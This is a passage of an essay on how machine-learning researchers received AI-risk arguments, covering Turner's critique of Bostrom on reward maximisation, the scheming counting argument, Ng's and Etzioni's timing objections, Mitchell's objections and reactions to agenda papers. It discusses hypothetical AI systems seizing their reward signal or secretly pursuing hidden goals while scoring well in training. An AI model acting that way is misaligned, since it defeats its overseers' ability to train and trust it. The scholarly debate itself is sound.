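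One commenter then recalled that Ada had asked them too, and said they had read *Superintelligence* and generally liked it but hadn't mentioned it in their answer. Ada explained that she had left this person out because they had become interested in safety before machine learning. She said she had written to five people, one of whom never answered.

The three weren't a random sample, since all of them had signed up for a course on alignment. Even if they had been, the share of people with their background who credit the book could be as low as 29 per cent. But their answers suggest that the book can persuade people who already know machine learning, which Ada had begun to doubt after reading it.

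### Turner's objection to Bostrom's account of reward

Alex Turner, by contrast, entered the field partly because of the book. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he quotes Bostrom's claim that reinforcement-learning methods typically create "a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". Bostrom infers that such a system, once intelligent enough, will tend to take control of the signal itself, a failure known as wireheading. He therefore considers reinforcement learning an unpromising way to give machines good values.

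Turner starts from what the training program actually does with the reward. Imagine a robot that can turn left or right, controlled by a network with a single adjustable value, θ. It turns right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so when θ is 0 it turns right half the time. Suppose it turns right and the reward function returns a number, R. A simple training rule of a kind that goes back to at least 1992 then raises θ by

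α × R × (1 − p)

where α, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers choose. With α = 0.1 and R = 1, θ rises by 0.05 and the chance of turning right goes from 50 to about 51 per cent. With R = 10, θ rises by 0.5 and the chance goes to about 62 per cent.

The reward controls how strongly the program reinforces what the robot has just done. In this example the network never receives R as an input, and once training is over nobody needs to calculate it. The robot turns right more often, but nothing in the rule gives it the aim of collecting rewards. A larger network might develop something like an aim, but, as with the coin in Shah's example, the reward alone doesn't settle what it would be. (Practical methods usually replace R with a measure of how much better the result was than expected, a complication that Turner leaves to a footnote.)

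Turner wrote in 2024 that researchers had never used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally sought to maximise its reward. He also wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers determine the reward, had become one of the best tools for aligning models, and that GPT-4 as people knew it depended on this method. Bostrom had therefore dismissed the kind of method that turned out to work. Turner regretted spending thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking, partly because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek to maximise reward.

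Papers on reinforcement learning routinely say that agents maximise reward, so a reader trained in the field could easily have made the same mistake as Bostrom. Turner didn't attribute the mistake to Bostrom's being a philosopher. He guessed that the habit came from control engineers in the 1950s who talked about minimising cost.

### The replies to Turner

Some replies to Turner were about which systems Bostrom had in mind. One commenter quoted a passage on programs that gradually learn an evaluation function, such as a backgammon program that improves its estimates of how good each position is. Such a program can compare the positions it could reach and move to the one with the highest expected future reward. Because it chooses moves this way, it is fairer to say that it seeks reward.

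The dispute was sharpest over AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. A critic argued that with enough search, such a program will find the winning moves whatever habits its network has learned. When programs of this type are ahead, they will give up pieces or territory to make victory more certain, because they are rewarded for winning regardless of the margin. Turner answered that AlphaZero was still extremely good without the search, so he didn't think its skill came mainly from directly optimising the reward.

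Another critic thought Bostrom was describing a machine that keeps learning as it acts and aims at long-term consequences. Models like GPT-4 were not much like that, but developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models on long chains of reasoning. This critic expected later systems to differ even more from the ones Turner discussed. The newer training weakens any reassurance people might take from GPT-4, but it doesn't refute Turner's narrower point, because a reward can strengthen a habit of long-term planning without becoming the goal of the plans. Turner had excluded systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously. When a commenter described training a powerful model for a very long time to pursue outcomes, Turner agreed that it could be a very bad idea.

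One commenter distinguished a system that training has optimised for reward from one that is optimal for reward. A robot that seized its own reward signal could score higher than any robot that did its task as intended, so seizing the signal may well be the best solution to the problem as its engineers specified it. But training improves a network in small steps and may never reach that solution. Bostrom was reasoning about the best possible solution, and Turner about the training steps. Nobody has shown how close training would bring a system much more capable than today's to the best possible solution.

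Turner also attacked a newer argument related to Bostrom's treacherous turn. Joe Carlsmith, whose talk came last in the rating study, had argued that a model could score well in training while secretly pursuing any of a huge number of goals, whereas an honest model needs a fairly specific one, so training should, other things being equal, tend to produce schemers. Turner borrowed a reply from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who pointed out that similar reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary networks. A network learning to add whole numbers below 10,000 sees only some of the 100 million ordered pairs in training. Far more functions fit those pairs and get the rest wrong than get every pair right, yet networks do learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

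Defenders of the scheming argument replied that they had never meant to count functions in this way. One commenter who thought Turner was basically right still put the chance of scheming from the training he described at about 5 per cent, which is still worrying if the result could be a catastrophe.

If Turner is right about reward, an advanced machine is less certain to seize its reward signal, but the inner misalignment that troubled Shah is still possible. Turner's objection is also relevant to *Human Compatible*, because Russell describes engineers putting an objective into a machine that then pursues it, and most machine-learning systems don't receive their goals so directly.

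Turner read Bostrom's book in 2017, before his doctoral work on reward made this passage look like nonsense to him. A specialist who read it with that knowledge may have stopped trusting Bostrom there.

### Objections about timing

Andrew Ng's comparison with Mars is probably the best-known objection from a machine-learning researcher. He gave a fuller version in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which contrasts him with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking and doesn't mention Bostrom's book. Ng imagined that hundreds of years from now people had colonised Mars and were dying of pollution there. That would be a pressing problem, but nobody could work on it productively today. He thought evil AI might likewise be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know how to work on something so distant.

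Fortune (2016) quoted Ng as saying he had no objection to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one. But in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he complained that fears about AI were already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he thought the hype was also hiding a more serious problem, the loss of jobs.

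Part of Ng's case is now out of date. To show how far machines lagged behind people, he cited translation between English and Chinese, which machines did much worse despite being trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Language models now translate between the two routinely, although they still need far more text than a person does.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of the main American AI society about when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and presented the results as evidence against Bostrom.

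Russell had taken part in Etzioni's survey and chosen "more than 25 years". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had never asked whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had asked highly cited AI researchers that question, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly. Bostrom had also written that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being close. Muehlhauser replied in much the same way to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who had said that any such risk was at least a few decades away.

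The two sides agreed about dates more than the headlines suggested. They disagreed about whether a danger several decades off deserved attention now, and Ng also questioned whether there was anything useful to do. A book that argues mainly that the danger is large doesn't answer Ng's question, which may be why some researchers were unmoved.

### Objections about mechanism

Other researchers objected that the machines in the books couldn't exist as described. Mitchell (2019), a computer science professor, made this argument against both Bostrom and Russell in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. She discussed Russell's example of a climate-control system that lowers carbon dioxide by reducing the human population to zero. She argued that such a machine would have to surpass people in general wisdom and social skills yet lack common sense.

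Mitchell thinks that a mind's abilities, emotions and goals develop together and can't easily be separated, so she concludes that engineers couldn't insert a goal into a generally intelligent machine. Its goals would grow out of its place in human society, tempered by common sense and social judgement. She admits she can't prove this.

Turner would agree with the first half of Mitchell's argument, that engineers don't simply insert goals, but the second half doesn't follow. A machine that learns from people may understand their values very well without acting on them, as a skilled fraudster does. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for this, but Mitchell thinks a generally intelligent machine couldn't behave this way. Neither Bostrom nor Mitchell had experimental evidence in 2019.

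A machine-learning researcher who reviewed *Superintelligence* at length in about 2016 made a related complaint. The reviewer accepted that most learning systems have an objective function, but said it suits narrow tasks such as classification and is a poor model of a "final goal". Even a simple person balances several conflicting goals, so the reviewer argued that a machine with only one would be worse than people in an important respect and wouldn't meet Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence. That argument depends heavily on the definition. A machine that was better than people at science, planning and persuasion could be dangerous even if it didn't meet it.

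The reviewer also disliked Bostrom's idea that a machine might use up resources forever to check its count of paperclips, and replied that an intelligent agent often waits when the outcome is uncertain and acting takes energy. This is true of an agent that values the resources it would use. If another check is worth a millionth of a unit to the agent and uses resources it values at a thousandth, it will stop. Bostrom's machine keeps checking because its goal puts no value on anything except paperclips, so the disagreement is about whether anybody would build a machine with such a goal.

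### Objections about the author and the tone

The same reviewer welcomed philosophers to the debate but thought Bostrom used technical language loosely. Terms such as "Bayesian agent" might impress general readers, but they made experts trust him less. The reviewer compared this to an Ian Fleming novel in which an armourer gives James Bond an automatic pistol and recommends a holster made for revolvers. The detail convinces most readers, but not those who know about guns. Turner's complaint about reward is a good example of this problem.

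This criticism applied much less to Russell. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander called *Human Compatible* "a crystallized proof" that top scientists thought the subject was worth writing books about. Russell also devoted a chapter to colleagues who disagreed, and adapted it into an article for engineers, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Mitchell criticized him despite his credentials, treating his argument as an expansion of Bostrom's and finding the same faults in it.

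The exchanges could be rude. Etzioni's article quoted an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom for including the quote. He said his key point had been that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and he agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied. Years later, TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports, LeCun called existential fears "preposterous" and compared them to those of an "apocalyptic cult". By then he was arguing with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him, so critics could no longer say that only outsiders were alarmed.

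Complaints about tone are hard to separate from other complaints. Someone who believes the danger is centuries away will find almost any warning hysterical, but might not mind the same words about a danger expected next year. The participants in the rating study who disliked an emphasis on fear may have objected partly to the claims themselves.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) met a similar objection about mechanism when Greg Kestin asked Nate Soares at Harvard about models that learn from human writing. His question resembles Mitchell's expectation that machines would take on human values from human culture, but it concerns systems people now use every day. That audience's reactions can't show how machine-learning researchers received the book.

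### Complaints about the agenda papers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* got a much friendlier reception. Amodei told Seth Baum on Conn's podcast that AI researchers had been "extremely positive", more so than he had expected. Even Etzioni told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought that much of the doubt among people like Etzioni came from not seeing how anyone could work on long-term risk, a difficulty Ng had also raised with his comparison to Mars. He thought the paper helped because it gave researchers problems they could write further papers on.

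A researcher can approve of an agenda paper and never act on it. Amodei said nobody had told him that researchers shouldn't work on such problems, but he was describing reactions two months after he published the paper, and people are usually polite to an author. He had heard people say that the social effects of AI were somebody else's job, and he didn't mind if a large part of the field thought so. Baum remembered mentioning such effects to fellow engineers, who would listen and then tell him to get back to work.

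Ada is the clearest example of a reader whom *Concrete Problems* put off. In 2019, the philosophy student who recommended *Superintelligence* to her also suggested reading Paul Christiano. Ada searched for his name and found the paper. It seemed to her a superficial list of good machine-learning practices, such as choosing suitable reward functions and using data that matched the task. She didn't see why anyone would write a whole paper about problems that obviously mattered in everyday work, and she assumed that companies would solve them because they needed to. The paper seemed to contain no mathematics, so she took it for philosophy.

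"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described problems so familiar to her that she didn't notice an argument for a separate field. Her complaint is almost the opposite of the usual one about Bostrom, whose machines were so unlike the ones she built that she couldn't judge his claims. Several of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed also expected ordinary engineering to deal with such problems. A reader with this reaction has little reason to publish it, so the shortage of public complaints about agenda papers is weak evidence that the papers rarely put anyone off.

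An advertisement for a machine-learning bootcamp for people interested in AI safety later helped change Ada's mind. The programme sounded very much like her daily work, whereas she had believed that her skills had nothing to do with the AI her friends worried about. She still wasn't convinced that the risk was real, but she could no longer use the irrelevance of her skills as a reason not to read about it.
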